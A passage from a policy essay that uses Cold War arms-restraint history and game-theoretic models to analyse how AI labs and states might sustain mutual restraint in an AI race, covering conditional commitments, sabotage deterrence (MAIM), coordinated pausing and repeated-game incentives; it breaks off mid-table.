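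Reagan still would not stop nuclear testing. In March 1986, the day after Reagan again rejected a mutual ban, Gorbachev promised not to test until the United States did. The White House spokesman explained that nuclear weapons remained "an important element of our deterrent force" (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Won't Test A-Arms if U.S. Doesn't*). The United States tested again that spring, but the Soviet Union did not resume. In August Gorbachev extended the halt to 1 January 1987 and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1* (1986), challenged Reagan to sign a test ban at their next summit. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, after another American test.

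American officials suspected propaganda. FBIS Trends (1986), a US government analysis of foreign media, judged that the August extension was aimed mainly at Reagan's critics in western Europe and the United States. Gorbachev had already responded to that suspicion in April, when he asked visiting members of Congress "why not catch Gorbachev at his word" if it was propaganda, according to the National Security Archive.

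The suspicion was reasonable, but it only partly explains the refusal. The American government believed it needed to test whether or not the Soviet Union did, so it would have had the same reason to continue even if the Soviet halt had been sincere and fully inspected. The rival in case A is in the same position. The halt may have done some good in other ways. In December 1987 the two countries signed a treaty that eliminated their intermediate-range missiles and provided for inspections on each other's territory, though it would be hard to show how much of that came from the halt and how much from Gorbachev's many other concessions.

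### The withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ground-based missiles. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use on or near a battlefield, from its surface ships and attack submarines. Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later. The National Security Archive (2016) describes the combined effect as "real disarmament at lightning speed". The two governments had not negotiated a treaty on these weapons, and neither could inspect what the other did with them.

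The conditions were unusually favorable. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved that summer, so short-range weapons based in Germany no longer faced an enemy army. A failed coup in Moscow in August had raised fears about who would control Soviet warheads if the country broke up. Bush wanted the warheads back in secure storage while Gorbachev could still give the order.

IAI counts this as another success for GRIT, but the documents suggest that Bush was taking up proposals Gorbachev had made years earlier. If so, Gorbachev had gone first, and he responded quickly because Bush had finally answered his offer. Bush's announcement probably did speed things up, because the Soviet Union dissolved in December, before a treaty could have been completed. But without a treaty, Russia never had to show what it had destroyed, and the United States later accused it of failing to keep all of its promises.

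### What the cases have in common

| First move | Value of what the state gave up | Could rivals check? | Could the state reverse it? | What the main rival did | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet test halt, 1958 | High | Not fully, underground | Within weeks | Tested first, then stopped until 1961 | None |
| Kennedy's halt, 1963 | Moderate, as underground tests continued | Yes | Within months | Matched it | Within two months |
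| Nixon's renunciation, 1969 | Low for a nuclear power | Hardly | Slowly, after destroying stocks | Signed the ban, then cheated | 1972, without inspections |
| Soviet test halt, 1985 | High | Mostly, and it offered inspections | Within weeks | Kept testing | None on a halt to testing |
| Bush's withdrawals, 1991 | Low after the Cold War | Partly | Slowly, after destroying warheads | Matched it in eight days | None |

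Both sides gave up little in 1963 and 1991, when rivals quickly and openly matched the first move. Gorbachev offered far more in 1985, including inspectors, but the United States did not stop testing in return. Whether the rival already wanted to act seems to have mattered more than how large or honest the offer was.

Whether states could check on each other mattered more to what happened afterward. The ban on atmospheric tests held among the states that signed it because other countries could detect an explosion from outside. Fears of cheating weakened the 1958 moratorium, even though the Soviet Union had probably not cheated, and the Biological Weapons Convention failed to stop one signatory from cheating. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR, 2026) says that unilateral measures are faster and more flexible than treaties but usually lack cooperative monitoring.

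Gorbachev and Eisenhower could risk a test halt partly because they could end it quickly, which also meant their rivals could not rely on it. Destroying warheads is more convincing because it is harder to reverse, but the United States and the Soviet Union, which did so in 1991, still had more than they needed.

The cases in this table can show that a mechanism is possible, and sometimes why it failed, but a government could not use them to estimate its own chances of success. Historians remember these cases because they were dramatic, and few people study small gestures that a rival ignored. All five cases also involve the same two rivals, and some led to others. The talks that began in 1958 led to the treaty of 1963, and Gorbachev's earlier proposals led to the withdrawals of 1991.

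### Applying the cases to AI

Some of these lessons do apply to AI. A company could declare a pause just after finishing a major model, as the Soviet Union did after finishing its tests, and its rivals would be right to give it little credit. Announcing a starting date could set off the same kind of rush as in the autumn of 1958, with companies starting their largest training runs early and testing them less. A pause would also need a clear definition, because a company could call its work small experiments, much as Eisenhower did with explosions of under a pound. Rivals would be more likely to take a pause seriously if the company offered inspection from the start. Gorbachev's offer of inspectors persuaded the American government to talk, after four months without Soviet tests had failed to do so.

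AI development is much harder to observe than an atmospheric nuclear test, which releases fallout that other countries can collect. A training run leaves no such trace. Outsiders can see a large data center and estimate its power use, but they cannot easily tell whether its chips are training a new model or serving customers. In this respect AI resembles the least encouraging of the five precedents, biological research, where permitted and forbidden work use the same equipment.

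AI development also moves faster than the nuclear arms race did. The first test moratorium lasted nearly three years and Gorbachev's about eighteen months, and neither superpower's arsenal became obsolete during either. In Gan's two-country scenario, a leader that stopped would lose its lead in about twelve months. A superpower with a large arsenal could therefore follow Osgood's sixth rule, to persist for a considerable time without an answer, but an AI developer that did so might lose its whole lead.

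Private companies have less freedom to wait than governments. The Soviet and American governments could pay their weapons laboratories to sit idle. A company that pauses has to satisfy its investors, and its board can replace the chief executive who promised the pause. A company can also do less to reassure a foreign government, which may care less about the company's intentions than about what the company's own government would do with the company's models.

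The biggest difference may be what the parties would have to give up. Kennedy kept underground testing, and Nixon and Bush kept the rest of the American nuclear arsenal. For a leading AI developer, the most capable system is what it is mainly competing to build. The history therefore supports limited first steps, such as publishing safety tests or admitting outside inspectors, more than it supports the hope that rivals will copy a company that stops building its best models.

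## Making restraint conditional on what others do

In case A of the two-lab example, a lab that stops first gains nothing by it, because its rival then gets 64 by racing and only 50 by stopping too. The rival would be better off if it could commit in advance to stopping when the other lab stops.

Suppose the labs choose in turn. Before the first lab chooses, the second binds itself to hold back if, and only if, the first does. The first lab can no longer get 64 by racing, since the second would race as well. It holds back because that gets it 50 instead of 30. The second lab keeps its promise and also gets 50. Without the promise, both would have raced and received 30 each, so the second lab gains 20 by binding itself.

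An unconditional promise to hold back would have failed, because the first lab would have raced and taken 64. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) makes the same point about the prisoner's dilemma and adds that conditional commitments are typically much harder to construct, probably because they bind a party to a more complex pattern of behavior.

We can also see the promise as one side of a trade. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bill and Rose each own a cap in the color the other prefers. Each would like to own both caps, so each does better by keeping their own cap, whatever the other does. But both would rather swap than not. If Rose can bind herself to hand over her cap once she has Bill's, Bill has a reason to go first.

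### Doubtful promises and hidden moves

The first lab takes a risk by relying on the promise. If it thinks the second lab will keep its word with probability *k*, stopping is worth 50*k* + 16(1 − *k*), while racing is still worth 30. Stopping is therefore better only if *k* is above about 41 per cent. The second lab can make its promise credible by agreeing to forfeit more than 14 if it breaks its word.

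Forfeits are hard to arrange. *Conditional Recall* (2025) lists the usual difficulties: contracts leave things out and cost money to enforce, reputation works only with accurate monitoring and patient players, and a mediator may have interests of its own. A contract between two labs would have to define "racing" well enough to cover kinds of research nobody had thought of when the labs signed it.

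A different problem arises if the second lab cannot see whether the first has stopped, and so cannot reliably match its response to the first lab's move. Suppose it recognizes a genuine stop with probability *v* and mistakes a pretended stop for a genuine one with probability *f*. The first lab's expected payoff is then 16 + 34*v* if it stops and 30 + 34*f* if it pretends to. Stopping is better only if *v* exceeds *f* by more than about 41 percentage points. If the second lab recognizes 90 per cent of genuine stops but is also fooled by 60 per cent of pretended ones, the gap is only 30 points, and the first lab does better by pretending.

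The two labs also bear different risks. The lab that stops first may end up with 16 if its rival breaks its promise, and the lab that promises may end up with 16 if its rival fakes the stop. Each might prefer the other's position, depending on whether it trusts its rival's word more than its own ability to check.

### Promises and threats

A party can attach a reward or a penalty to what its rival does. Schelling wrote in 1956, in a passage that *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) quotes, that a player "must commit himself to a conditional choice". He distinguished a promise from a threat by when the party has to do something it would rather not do. The party has to keep a promise if it works, but has to carry out a threat only if it fails.

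In case A, the successful promise requires the second lab to accept 50 when it could choose 64. The other half of its announcement, that it will race if the first lab races, needs no commitment because the lab would do so anyway, which makes it a warning rather than a threat.

A threat to attack a rival if it races also has to include a promise not to attack if it holds back, because the threat works only if the rival expects restraint to keep it safe. This requirement causes many of the problems with the best-known proposal for using threats to slow an AI race.

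### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a system of deterrence in which states respond to any rival's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. The methods range from covert operations that spoil a training run to physical attacks on data centers. They call this system Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

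We can treat the two labs in case A as states and add such a threat. If sabotage would leave a lone racer with nothing, a 22 per cent chance of it is enough to lower the value of racing alone from 64 to 50. But if sabotage only cancels the racer's progress, both states end up with 50. Racing alone then yields either 64 or 50, so a state loses nothing by trying.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raised this objection, observing that a state loses about as much by halting its program as by having a rival destroy it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the threat is useful even against a determined racer. The racer has to spend money protecting its data centers, and rivals can aim their threats at the most dangerous methods so that it chooses safer ones. Hendrycks and Khoja particularly want to deter "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems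 carry out AI research entirely by themselves. This is a reasonable defense of deterrence as a way to slow and redirect a race, rather than stop it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise finds it implausible that deterrence would halt progress permanently.

Whether sabotage would need a commitment is also debatable. A state in case A that holds back while its rival races gets 16 instead of 50, so it would accept a loss of up to 34 to undo the rival's move. Hendrycks and colleagues think the stakes are so high that states will act against threatening projects without a prior commitment. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for a RAND project, thinks the threat is not credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. If he is right, a state that carried out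 the threat would lose far more than it could recover. Threatening a campaign of small cyberattacks would be more credible, but the attacks would be less likely to stop a well-protected project.

States may sabotage rivals even when those rivals show restraint. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China in a single-round prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation yields the highest economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium. Each state sabotages the other whatever the other does, so restraint protects neither of them. MAIM works only if states do not sabotage rivals that restrain themselves. Root finds that "wonder weapons", repeated play and the possibility of preemptive strikes all make the rivalry worse, and that cooperation may return once the model includes accumulating dangers such as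 misuse and misalignment.

A state can spare restrained rivals from sabotage only if it knows which ones they are. False alarms cause needless attacks, and they also weaken deterrence, because a state gains less from restraint if it may be attacked anyway. Suppose a state in case A has a 20 per cent chance of losing everything to an attack even if it holds back. Restraint is then worth 40 to it instead of 50, and the chance of an attack on a racer has to be above 37.5 per cent, instead of 22, to deter it from racing.

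AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives reasons to expect governments to misjudge their rivals' progress often. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was racing ahead, when it was only preparing a national cloud service. They might also miss a new design that needed few chips. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a model built for considerably less than American companies spent on theirs. A government that suspects a breakthrough but can't confirm it may attack early, and its rival, knowing this, may attack earlier still. Spying to check on a rival's progress can also turn into stealing its methods, which speeds up the race.

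Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They argue that states will spy on each other and prepare attacks anyway, so it is better to agree on escalation steps and verification methods. They write that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months or years, which would leave time to respond. They also deny that a threat needs a precise threshold. Their example is that no rival has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, even though the United States has never said exactly what would bring a nuclear response. This is weak evidence, because rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone.

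They are right that refusing to discuss sabotage would not make it go away. But a standing policy of sabotage would give each government more reason to prepare attacks and to fear them. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". *Against racing to AGI* also warns that if AI projects became resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain.

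Mazarr proposes the reverse, that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI programs and also improve their defenses. This would reduce the fear of a surprise attack but also remove a penalty for racing, so it could not end a prisoner's dilemma. He is less worried about this because he expects superintelligence to arrive through many gradual, uneven steps that don't give anyone total dominance. He also wants the United States to keep investing so that it doesn't fall decisively behind.

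### Programs that read each other

The conditional promise in case A worked because one lab agreed to go first. If both labs promise only to follow, both can keep their promises while racing at full speed. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* credits Nigel Howard with the first study, in 1971, of conditional commitments in the prisoner's dilemma. In his games, however, only one player at a time could make its choice depend on the other's.

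In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz found a way for both to do it at once, which he called program equilibrium. Each player hands in a computer program instead of choosing an action. Each program can read the text of the other before it decides what to do. The simplest useful program has two lines:

- If the other program is identical to this one, hold back.
- Otherwise, race.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* calls such a program CliqueBot. If both labs in case A submit it, the programs match, both labs hold back and each gets 50. If one lab submits anything else, its rival races, and the lab can get at most 30. Neither lab gains by changing its program, so restraint is now a Nash equilibrium, without either lab having to move first. The game would otherwise have no equilibrium with restraint.

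Mutual racing is also still an equilibrium. If one lab submits a program that always races, the other can't do better than 30 with any program, so it might as well submit the same one. Conditional commitment therefore turns a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem.

This problem is easier than the one in case B, where a lab had to be 80 per cent confident in its rival before it held back. The two-line program races against everything except its own copy, so a lab that submits it against a rival that always races still gets 30. The lab loses nothing by submitting it, unless the rival has written a program that singles it out for worse treatment. Mutual racing was coalition-proof in the original game but no longer is, because the labs can switch to the two-line program together and neither then has a reason to abandon it.

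*A Commitment Folk Theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) analyzes games in which each of two players may make a conditional commitment or play the original game without one. With a suitable set of commitments, every feasible pair of payoffs can arise in equilibrium as long as each player gets at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent. In case A, a lab can always secure 30 by racing, so 50 for each lab and 30 for each lab can both arise in equilibrium.

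The theorem also covers many unequal bargains. Suppose the labs agree that the second will always hold back, while the first will race with probability 0.58 and otherwise hold back too. The first lab can then expect a payoff of about 58 and the second just over 30, which is slightly more than the second would get from a race. A lab might get this bargain by committing to it before its rival commits to anything. So the theorem shows that conditional commitments can support restraint, but two labs could still spend a long time arguing over the terms.

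The two-line program is also fragile. If a lab added a comment to its copy, or wrote the same rule in different words, its rival would race. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes later programs that hold back when they can prove that the other program will reciprocate, so the texts need not match. Another design holds back unconditionally with some small probability, and otherwise simulates the rival's program and copies its move. The random step stops two such programs from simulating each other forever. In case A, if the probability is 5 per cent, a rival that always races can expect 31.7 against this program, and one that always holds back gets 50.

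The closest thing an AI company has to readable source code is a contract, a charter or a statute. *Conditional Recall* notes that code-based commitment has problems when the other side cannot inspect all the code or can change it after inspection. Both problems are worse for a company, whose directors can reinterpret or amend a charter. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) adds that players may be unwilling to reveal their strategies or their models' source code. The theory is most useful as a guide to drafting commitments. A lab that says "we will stop if you will" should write down what counts as stopping and accept a rival's equivalent promise even if the wording differs.

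### Do similar reasoners need a promise?

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued in *Scientific American* in 1983 that cooperation needs no commitment if the players reason alike. If two players in a prisoner's dilemma are equally rational, and each knows this about the other, they will reach the same conclusion. So either both will cooperate or both will defect, and since both prefer mutual cooperation, each should cooperate. Hofstadter called this superrationality. When he put a version of the game to 20 acquaintances, 14 defected.

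The argument can hold even if the players aren't identical. Suppose a lab in case A believes that its rival's choice will match its own with probability *m*. If it treats its own choice as evidence of its rival's, it expects 50*m* + 16(1 − *m*) from restraint and 30*m* + 64(1 − *m*) from racing. Restraint has the higher expected payoff when *m* is above about 71 per cent.

A causal decision theorist, who judges a choice only by what it brings about, rejects this calculation. If similar reasoning produces both labs' decisions, one lab's restraint is evidence that its rival will hold back too, but it does not cause the rival to do so. Whatever the rival does, the lab gets 14 more by racing. Hofstadter's defenders can answer that two labs that reason his way get 50 each, while two causal reasoners get 30 each. The causal theorist can accept this and still maintain that a lab cannot choose how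 its rival reasons.

Philosophers still disagree about this, but a lab can avoid the dispute by making its choice visible or its program readable. The rival's behavior then depends on what the lab does, and both theories recommend restraint. Without such a link, a lab would need evidence that if it decides to stop, its rival will too. The current race is not evidence of that, because each lab would race in case A even if they reasoned quite differently.

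### More than two parties

A promise to follow one rival does little in a race between five labs, since the other three may continue. An assurance contract deals with this by taking effect only if enough parties sign. In 1989 the economists Mark Bagnoli and Barton Lipman analyzed a version for public goods such as street lights. People offer contributions, and the organizer goes ahead if the offers reach a set total and returns the money if they don't. Bagnoli and Lipman showed that, under a stricter equilibrium condition than Nash's, well-informed people will offer enough whenever the good is worth its cost to them.

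Suppose five labs would get 50 each if all held back and 30 each if all raced, and a contract to hold back binds them only if all five sign. A lab that signs never has to hold back alone. If the other four have signed, its signature raises its payoff from 30 to 50; otherwise it changes nothing. The contract may still fail, because a lab has no reason to sign when nobody else is signing.

In 1998, the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a remedy called the dominant assurance contract, in which the organizer pays a bonus to everyone who signed if too few others do. With a bonus of 1, a lab that signs gets 31 instead of 30 if the contract fails, and 50 instead of 30 if its signature completes the contract. Signing is better in both cases, so all five labs sign and the organizer pays nothing. The bonus can overcome doubt about whether others will sign, but if one lab is determined to race,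 the organizer pays the other four and the race goes on.

A contract that takes effect only when every lab signs gives each lab a veto. If four signatures are enough, the contract can take effect even if one lab refuses, but a lab that sees four others sign can stay out and race against restrained rivals. In a prisoner's dilemma, every lab would prefer to be the one that stays out. Drafters face the same choice when they set the number of ratifications a treaty needs to enter into force.

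Experiments suggest that many people like conditional arrangements. In 2001 Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr asked participants how much they would give to a common fund for each possible average gift by the others. About half gave more when others gave more, and about a third gave nothing whatever the others did. Johannes Reischmann and Jörg Oechssler reported in 2018 that groups contributed more when members could make offers that took effect only if total contributions reached a chosen level. Timothy Cason and Robertas Zubrickas found in 2017 that refund bonuses like Tabarrok's helped groups reach their target. However, the experimenters collected the money, so participants could not break a promise once its condition was met, as AI labs could.

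### Pledges with penalties for breaking them

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies pledges that developers can break. It starts from the race model in *To regulate or not*. In that model, when carelessness makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the dilemma zone covers values of *r*, the probability of a setback, between 0.33 and 0.78.

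In this version of the model, two developers can pledge to be careful before the race starts, and the pledge counts only if both make it. A developer that refuses to pledge is not punished for being careless. If a developer pledges and then cheats, its partner or an outside institution can punish it by slowing it down. In the main example, the penalty cuts a cheater's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, compared with 1 for a careful developer.

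As before, developers imitate whoever is doing well. When *r* is low, careless developers that openly refuse to pledge take over. In the lower part of the dilemma zone, the most common type pledges, keeps its word if its partner also pledges, punishes cheats, and is careless with anyone who refuses to pledge. This type makes the same conditional promise as the second lab in case A. At higher risks, most developers are careful without any pledge.

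Han and colleagues compare voluntary pledges with a rule that punishes all carelessness. If punishing sets the punisher back only a little and the punished developer a lot, the rule also suppresses fast development when the risk *r* is below 0.33 and developers are better off taking it. Pledges avoid this because developers that gain from speed don't sign. A regulator therefore doesn't have to know how risky the technology is, which is hard to find out before people use it widely.

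This advantage depends on the assumption, shared with the earlier model, that a disaster destroys only the gains of developers that took risks. A developer that openly refuses to pledge therefore mostly risks its own gains. If its system could harm everyone, the freedom to refuse would be the scheme's main weakness, and a rule binding all developers might be worth some lost innovation.

When punishing a cheat slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers pledge and then cheat. In the paper's example, a careful developer with a speed of 1 loses all of it by punishing. An institution avoids this problem because it is not in the race. Its penalties produce similar results, though halving them makes carelessness more common in the dilemma zone. Both kinds of punishment depend on somebody noticing the breach, which the model assumes will happen.

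### Pausing when a model fails a test

In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett applied conditional restraint to the leading AI companies, in a scheme called coordinated pausing. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, describes how it works:

1. Evaluators test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
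3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the capability and look for ways to make it safe.
5. Work resumes when the models meet safety thresholds set in advance.

Here restraint depends on a test result as well as on what rivals do. One advantage is that a failed test gives all the developers the same reason to stop at the same time. The result may also persuade two labs in case A that the probabilities of disaster are those of case B, and then neither will want to race against a rival that has stopped. But a developer whose model might fail has a reason to test it less thoroughly, and its competitors might welcome that if a failure would stop their work too. The scheme therefore needs evaluators that the developers do not control.

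Alaga and Schuett proposed several versions. In one, each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. In another, the developers sign an agreement with each other. In an intermediate version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses.

Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, explains why the stronger versions may be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade, and courts ordinarily condemn agreements between competitors to limit output, whatever the reasons for them. An agreement to pause is, in form, an agreement not to develop or sell products. Separate contracts with an auditor are easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still reduce another's output. Voluntary pausing raises little concern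 because the companies have not agreed to anything.

The features that would make the promise credible, such as a duty to notify rivals, verification and penalties for leaving, are also the evidence a prosecutor would need. Arguing that the pause was for safety might not help. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defense from an association of engineers, which had banned competitive bidding because, it argued, price competition would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a pause that followed a failed test, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on outsiders. But even if a company's lawyers expected to win, they would have to consider years of litigation and triple damages.

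Three years after Alaga and Schuett's paper, Felstead still described their scheme as the most developed proposal for a pause, though by then Anthropic had said it would expect to pause if other leading developers verifiably did. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into their own guidance on collaboration between competitors, and new guidance could specify which pauses a court should judge on their merits. A law requiring developers to stop at set thresholds would mostly remove the antitrust problem, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy, but Felstead saw no sign that Congress would soon pass one. Such a law would also bind only developers under US jurisdiction. To make American restraint depend on Chinese restraint, Congress would have to write that condition into the law, and somebody would have to judge whether China had met it.

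## Testing whether mutual restraint can enforce itself

After two labs have both stopped racing, each must still decide every month whether to resume. In case A, a lab gains by racing against a restrained rival, so it will resume if it considers only the present. It may hold back if it expects the breach to hurt it later.

### The threat to race again

Suppose the labs play case A repeatedly, with a new prize each round. Both follow what game theorists call a grim trigger strategy: they hold back until one of them races, and after that both race forever. A lab that breaks the arrangement gains 14 in that round (64 − 50) and loses 20 in every later one (50 − 30).

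Let δ be the weight a lab gives to the next round relative to the present one. Holding back forever is worth 50/(1 − δ), and a breach is worth 64 + 30δ/(1 − δ). Holding back is at least as good as a breach when 34δ ≥ 14, which means δ ≥ 14/34, or about 0.41.

The weight δ depends on the lab's patience and on the chance that there will be a next round. If a lab values next year's payoff at 90 per cent of this year's, and sees an even chance that something outside its control will end the race before then, its δ is 0.45 for one-year rounds. A round lasts as long as a rival takes to notice a breach and respond. If that took two years, δ would be about 0.20 and the threat would fail.

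In Case B, mutual restraint needs no threat to sustain it, because a lab that abandons it loses immediately. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) derives the same kind of threshold for five standard games. The threshold is zero in only one of them, again because the cooperative outcomes are already best responses.

The punisher also has to be willing to punish. In another of the five games, a helper punishes by withholding help, which earns her 1 each round. If she relents, she gets 2 once and nothing afterward, so she keeps withholding only if her δ is at least 0.5. Case A is simpler because racing is a lab's best reply to a rival that races.

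The labs might still prefer to forgive each other, because after a breach both would gain by going back to restraint. But a lab that expects instant forgiveness has no reason to avoid a breach. As a compromise, the labs could race for one round and then return to restraint. The lab that breached would then lose 20 in the next round only, so the threat deters a breach if δ is at least 0.7.

Mutual restraint would break down if both labs knew which round was last. Nobody could punish a breach in that round, so both would race in it. Neither would then have anything to lose by racing in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Players do not always follow this reasoning all the way back. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), 25 language models played ten-round games, and some still cooperated most of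 the time in the tenth. Others went from cooperating more than 54 per cent of the time in round nine to not cooperating at all in round ten. Nobody will announce the last round of an AI race, but a lab that thinks it is about to win may act as if the current round were the last.

Even if labs are patient enough to sustain mutual restraint, racing forever remains an equilibrium, because a lab gains nothing by holding back against a rival that always races. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) draws on the folk theorem, a result about endlessly repeated games, to argue that repetition adds cooperative equilibria without removing the bad ones, and that the players may disagree about which to choose. Like conditional commitment, repetition can therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem.

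### If the winner ends the game

The usual objection is that an AI race will not be repeated, because the first party to get far enough ahead will win for good. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who argued in 2024 that AI arms control would be unstable because "breakout" is too easy. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian research organization, says the first-mover advantage turns nuclear-style deterrence "from a stalemate into a sprint". It describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know the technology is unsafe, but each is more afraid of the other getting it first.

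The possibility that a race ends by chance simply lowers δ. A breakout is worse for cooperation, because the party that breaks the agreement causes the ending and collects the reward. If a lab that breaches in case A has a probability *w* of winning outright before its rival can respond, and then keeps getting 64 a round, the required δ rises from 14/34 to 14/(34 × (1 − *w*)). This is 0.59 when *w* is 0.3 and 0.82 when *w* is 0.5. Once *w* is above about 0.59, no amount of patience is enough to sustain cooperation.

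So the objection is right if a breach would probably win, which depends on how large *w* is. For states, *w* may be smaller than it looks. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that AGI will not give any country a reliable way to disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival or block its missiles. In his view, even a state with a huge economic and military lead could not safely invade such a rival, because the rival would survive to respond. But in the same collection, Karl Mueller points out that stability depends on what leaders believe. A government that fears a disarming strike may attack first, even if such a strike is not technically feasible. Companies have no equivalent of a nuclear deterrent, and one that falls far enough behind may go out of business.

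A disaster can also end the game for everyone, including the party that cheated. The payoffs of 64 and 30 already allow for losing the current prize, but not for losing all the later ones. If a disaster wiped out the later prizes too, the required δ in case A would fall from 0.41 to about 0.32. People who expect a breakout to be decisive usually expect very powerful systems, which may also be the hardest to control.

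In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft, Stafford and Trager (2022) model two states in a race with a finish line. The leader could pay the follower not to compete, but would stop paying once it was so far ahead that the follower could no longer threaten to resume. A follower that foresees this refuses the deal. Paying everything at the start doesn't work either, since the follower could take the money and keep racing.

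Stafford and Trager find that sharing some technology can work where payments fail, because it keeps the follower close enough for its threat to stay credible. They compare this to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that give up nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power. When the rewards for winning are high, a bargain is possible only if the gap between the two states is neither too large nor too small.

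These replies narrow the objection but do not refute it. The threat of racing later can deter a breach while both parties are still in contention and a breach would take a long time to bring any benefit, but it cannot deter a party that could win with a single secret advance.

### Keeping pace with safety

*Racing to Ruin* assumed that a firm that stopped could never restart. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, dated September 2026, Fudenberg and Koh let firms change speed whenever they like. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had just called for "pacing the frontier", meaning slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to.

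Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold, which could stand for the state of alignment research, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, both firms face a hazard that depends on the size of the gap. As before, a disaster ends both firms' profits.

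Two firms that have gone past the threshold remain in danger even if they pause, until safety catches up with their capability. In *Racing to Ruin*, by contrast, the danger ended when development stopped.

A firm's profit at any moment is e^(α*A* − β*B*), where *A* is its own capability and *B* is its rival's. Its own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at rate β. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. They discount future profits at rate *r*.

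Fudenberg and Koh compare two plans. Under the racing plan, both firms always go at full speed. Under the pacing plan, tied firms that have reached the threshold advance with it at speed *g*. If one firm is ahead, the follower races to catch up, and the leader chooses whether to wait for the follower. Each firm's speed depends only on where the two firms and the threshold are now. A plan is an equilibrium if neither firm could gain by departing from it at any point.

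### The two cutoffs

Firms that race from the threshold face a growing hazard. Fudenberg and Koh summarize it as the effective hazard, the constant hazard under which racing would be worth as much to the firms as it is under the growing one.

If two tied firms pace, their profits grow at rate *g*(α − β) with no danger, so pacing is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) per unit of current profit. If they race, their profits grow at the full rate α − β but they face the effective hazard *h*, so racing is worth 1/(*r* − (α − β) + *h*). Pacing is worth more when *h* is above the lower cutoff, (1 − *g*)(α − β).

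Below this cutoff, two firms tied at the threshold cannot keep pacing forever in equilibrium. Either could race instead and guarantee itself at least the value of mutual racing, because its rival cannot go any faster and so can neither overtake it nor add to the danger. Both firms earn more by racing than by pacing, so neither would want a binding agreement to pace. If the danger to everyone else is still unacceptable, someone who takes that danger into account has to impose the restraint.

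The upper cutoff, (1 − *g*)α, applies to a leader at the threshold whose rival is behind and will race whatever happens. If the leader slows to the speed of safety, it gives up growth of (1 − *g*)α but avoids all danger until the rival catches up. Above the cutoff, slowing is worth the lost growth, so the racing plan is no longer an equilibrium, though the pacing plan still is.

Between the cutoffs, both plans are equilibria. The cutoffs are (1 − *g*)β apart, which reflects the harm that a rival's progress does to a firm. A firm that slows down is spared some of that harm only if its rival slows down too.

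### A slowdown that only works if the rival joins in

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1, the discount rate is 3 and safety advances at half of full speed. The cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0. The hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, at a rate that makes the effective hazard 0.9. Both plans are equilibria because 0.9 lies between the cutoffs.

Mutual pacing is worth 0.400 per unit of current profit, and mutual racing is worth 0.345. The difference in danger is much larger. Under the example's formulas, two racing firms have about an 80 per cent chance of disaster within one unit of time, while two pacing firms have no chance of it.

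Now suppose one firm is at the threshold, 0.1 ahead of its rival, and tries slowing down. It paces for 0.2 units of time while the rival races and catches up. What the slowdown is worth depends on what the rival does next:

| What the firms do | Value to the leader |
|---|---|
| Both race from the start | 0.3448 |
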